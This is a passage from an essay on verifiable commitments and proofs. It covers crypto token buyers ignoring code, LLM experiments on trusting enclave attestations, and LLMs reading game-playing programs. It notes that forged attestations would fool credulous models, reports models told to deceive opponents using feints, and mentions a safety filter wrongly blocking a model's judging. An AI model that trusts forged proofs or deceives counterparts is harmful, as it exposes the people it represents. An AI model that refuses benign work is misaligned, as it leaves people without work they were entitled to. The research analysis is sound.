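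Using price data collected by the law professor Robert Bartlett, Cohney and colleagues found that tokens whose sellers promised to delay insiders' sales earned better returns than tokens without that promise. Among tokens with the promise, those that had it in code did no better than those that didn't. In Bartlett's regressions, promises to limit supply were also associated with higher returns, but putting the limits in code had no consistent, significant effect. Buyers who reasoned as Grossman's do would instead have treated a promise without code much like no promise at all.

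Other signs also suggest that few buyers looked at the code. Of the five most popular English-language websites that rated offerings, only one gave any information about code, and it gave little. A bestselling investors' guide didn't include the code among the materials it told readers to study. Some sellers paid for audits, but the auditors looked for weaknesses that hackers could exploit, not for promises missing from the code.

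### How far the token evidence goes

This is the closest field test of the argument covered here. The promises were commitments, because writing them into the code would have removed options the founders might later want. Proving them should have been easy, since each token was already a program and the seller only had to add a rule. Anyone could inspect the code of most tokens before buying. Buyers could also respond by degrees, through the price, and the unraveling argument is strongest when they can.

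The more often sincere sellers put their promises in code, the more buyers should have doubted promises made without it. Suppose 80% of sellers meant each promise they made, and everyone who put a promise in code meant it. Then 32 of the 40 sellers that promised to limit supply would be sincere, and 29 of those 32 used code. Only 3 of the 11 sellers without code would be sincere, so a buyer's estimate of the chance that such a seller was sincere should have fallen from 80% to 27%.

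Missing code was weaker evidence of insincerity when sellers promised to delay insider sales. On the same assumption, about 29 of the 36 sellers that made this promise were sincere, but only 11 of the 36 put it in code. About 18 of the 25 without code were therefore sincere, so a buyer's belief that such a seller was sincere should have fallen only to 0.71. Buyers could reasonably overlook missing code for this promise because most sincere sellers left it uncoded. They had less excuse for overlooking it when a seller promised to limit supply.

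However, returns may not reveal whether buyers penalized uncoded promises. If buyers paid less for those tokens at the outset, the tokens could have earned the same returns afterwards as all the others. Cohney and colleagues acknowledge that they had no natural experiment to measure the effect on the initial price. They argue that the number of mismatches between promises and code among the largest offerings suggests that buyers were indifferent. They are probably right, but a sample of the 50 biggest fundraisers leaves out any seller that raised too little because buyers punished it for missing code.

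Buyers may also have had other reasons to trust a promise. Founders care about their reputations, and a court might enforce the marketing documents. But Cohney and colleagues think the legal protection was much weaker than in ordinary investment markets, and they found that founders could buy reputation too, since some rating sites charged for ratings. Or buyers may have been caught up in a bubble and not cared about these protections, perhaps because they expected to resell before a broken promise could hurt them.

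The data also don't show which sellers later broke their word. Cohney and colleagues read the code as a sophisticated but busy investor would, so they may have missed some protections. They also didn't study the offerings of 2018, when the market was more mature. They mention that new websites were starting to certify tokens, and that prices may have fallen that year partly because investors had finally read the code, but they offer no evidence for this explanation of the fall.

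The study does establish that a public proof can go unused on a large scale. Most of these buyers were presumably not programmers, and for a few tokens, only a specialist could decipher the available code. Language models can read code with far less effort, so they might not make the same mistake.

### Language models and attestations

In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how language models respond to claims and proofs about an enclave that is supposed to forget what it learns. The inventor's agent in an NDAI agreement is the counterpart, and it has to decide how far to trust a claim that the other side cannot misuse what it learns.

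Bottazzi and Park had become interested in the question after an experiment with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. They expected language models to form more alliances when the models could negotiate in such an enclave, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones and exchanged fewer messages. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models couldn't tell a protected setting from an unprotected one.

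In the main experiment, a buyer's agent asked for the full technical details of an invention, and one of ten language models replied for the inventor. A second model scored each reply from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (complete disclosure). Each of the ten models was tested on ten inventions in four scenarios, with five repetitions, for a total of 2,000 runs.

| What the instructions and tools told the model | Average disclosure |
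| --- | --- |
| It is not in an enclave, and messages may leak | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave, with no means of checking | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and an attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, and an attestation check fails | 0.091 |

The claim alone raised disclosure by almost half, and proof added very little. A failed check cut disclosure to less than a third of what the models revealed when they knew they had no protection. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can detect signs of danger but can't reliably verify safety.

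The averages conceal large differences between models.

| Model | No enclave | Bare claim | Check passes | Check fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
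| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 trusted the bare claim almost completely, so it had little left to disclose when the proof arrived. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to how a careful counterpart should behave, since the claim hardly changed its disclosure and the proof more than doubled it. Three models disclosed less after a successful check than after a bare claim, and two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, account for the small average effect. Without those two, a successful check raises average disclosure from 0.39 to 0.54.

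Those two models revealed nothing in at least half of their replies after a passing check. They are unlikely to have treated a valid certificate as bad news. The version with a check also included an instruction to call a tool before replying and take the result into account, which may have changed how the models approached the task or reminded them that there was something to worry about.

The cleanest comparison is therefore between a passing and a failing check, because the instructions were identical and only the result differed. All ten models disclosed more when the check passed, so they did use the proof, even if several also trusted a claim without one. The conclusion that models can't reliably verify safety therefore seems a little too pessimistic.

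The size of the effect of an unproven claim is also uncertain. Bottazzi and Park compared it with an explicit statement that there was no enclave, rather than with instructions that did not say either way, so part of the rise from 0.303 to 0.445 may come from removing a warning. The claim also appeared in the model's own instructions, which come from the side it works for. A claim to be bound would come from the other party, which the model has more reason to doubt.

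Bottazzi and Park didn't run the models in an enclave, and they made up the attestations. They did this to save time and money, and they note that a real enclave would have hidden the replies they needed to score. This matters little for their purposes, since a model sees only the text that a tool returns, but it exposes a risk for a counterpart. A model that trusts a passing check will also trust a forged report if the tool accepts it. Bottazzi and Park also had to assume that more disclosure means more confidence in the enclave, although a model may hold back for other reasons.

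The most important gap is that the experiment didn't test the case the unraveling argument is about, in which the other side could have provided a proof but didn't. When the model had only a bare claim, it was also told that no tools were available, so nobody had withheld a proof. When a check failed, the model had direct evidence that something was wrong, not just a missing proof. The experiment therefore shows only that models are somewhat credulous when proof is impossible and very cautious when a proof fails.

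### Can models use the proofs they get?

A counterpart benefits from seeing a claimant's code only if it can work out what the code will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this ability with 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Random guessing would be right half the time.

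The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 88% right after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they scrambled almost every name in the code, so it wasn't relying on labels such as "Tit for Tat". Asking models to reason step by step helped a lot. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40% to 80% on the original programs. Programs that randomise were harder to predict.

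At 88% accuracy, reading code provides useful evidence but falls well short of proof. Suppose a counterpart in the ten-unit example misreads 12% of programs, whether or not the claimant is bound. If the share of bound agents is p = 0.3, seeing a program that looks bound raises the counterpart's belief that the claimant is bound to 0.76, so it should concede. At p = 0.1, its belief rises only to 0.45, so it should resist. Conceding to a program that looks bound makes sense only if at least 17% of agents are bound.

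The models would probably do worse against a hostile author, because the programs in the test weren't written to deceive the reader. On the other hand, these were models from 2025, and a counterpart could demand a much simpler program than most of the 239, or a formal proof that a checker can verify without judgement.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other. Before writing each new program, a model could read the one its opponent had used in the previous round, and each program received its opponent's current code when it ran. Only the models told to deceive their opponents wherever it would help used feints, and they didn't do much better than their opponents. Models told to cooperate without exploiting anyone relied heavily on countermeasures against exploitation. Being able to read their opponents' code seems to have given the honest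 players a fair chance to defend themselves.

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a tournament for programs that could read each other's code, and the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Glass (2026) cites this in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* as evidence that analysing an arbitrary program used to be hopeless in practice. Glass argues that if an entrant today would ask a language model to summarise the opponent's code, the players might as well publish their strategies in plain English.

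In Glass's game, one player reads the other's written strategy, then either splits a sum of money equally or takes all of it. A language model reads both strategies and determines what the first player's strategy implies. Each of nine strategies played all nine in both roles. Mirror, which shares only with players that would share with it, won with 59.1 points. A strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and one that always takes scored 40.4.

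Three models from two companies made nearly identical decisions. The two that Glass used as a check agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings. They disagreed only on borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counts as subsidising exploiters. (In eight rounds, a safety filter mistook one of the strategies for a cybersecurity risk and kept Claude Fable 5 from judging it, so another model took over. A counterpart may fail to read a proof for reasons that have nothing to do with the claimant.)

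Perfect transparency didn't prevent every conflict. One strategy takes from players that share with everybody, because their generosity rewards exploiters. Another takes from any player that would exploit those generous players. Both share with ordinary cooperators, but they take from each other even though each reads the other's strategy correctly.

All of this depends on the published text determining each player's decision, which the game guarantees. Without that guarantee, a player could take Mirror's place, publish Mirror's text and then take everything anyway, even from its own copy. By Glass's scoring formula, that player would score about 61.0 points and win, assuming the others treated it as they treat Mirror. A claimant that shows one program and runs another is in the same position.

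### What a direct test would look like

Every player in these games also has to publish its program or strategy, so no model had to judge a player that refused. The always-taking strategy in Glass's tournament announces that it always takes, and only the unconditionally generous player shares with it. A player using that strategy would have had reason to withhold it. The other players might have treated a missing strategy as an admission of bad intent, depending on what their own strategies instructed the model to do without evidence.

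The ten-unit example suggests a more direct test, in which a language model would play the counterpart and meet claimants that say they are bound. The best setting is p = 0.7, because at p = 0.3 the counterpart should resist with or without a missing proof. The experimenter would tell the model that a share q of bound claimants have a free proof and always send it, that nobody can forge one, and that this claimant has sent no proof. Only q would change between versions.

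As calculated earlier, the correct belief falls from 0.7 at q = 0 to zero at q = 1, and a model that reasons correctly should switch from conceding to resisting when q passes about 0.36. A credulous model would keep conceding at higher values, as the receivers in the laboratory did. A model that treats any missing proof as a failed one would resist even at q = 0, when no claimant could have sent proof, and this would cause conflict in 70% of encounters.

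The version with q at zero is essential because without it an experimenter couldn't tell good reasoning from general suspicion. It would also help to ask the model for its belief as well as its decision, as Jin and colleagues did with their receivers. At q = 1, a model that reports a belief of 0.5 and one that reports 0 would both resist, but only the second has drawn the full conclusion from the missing proof. If the claimant lowered its demand to 6 units, the counterpart should concede at any belief of 0.2 or more, so the first model should concede and the second should still resist.
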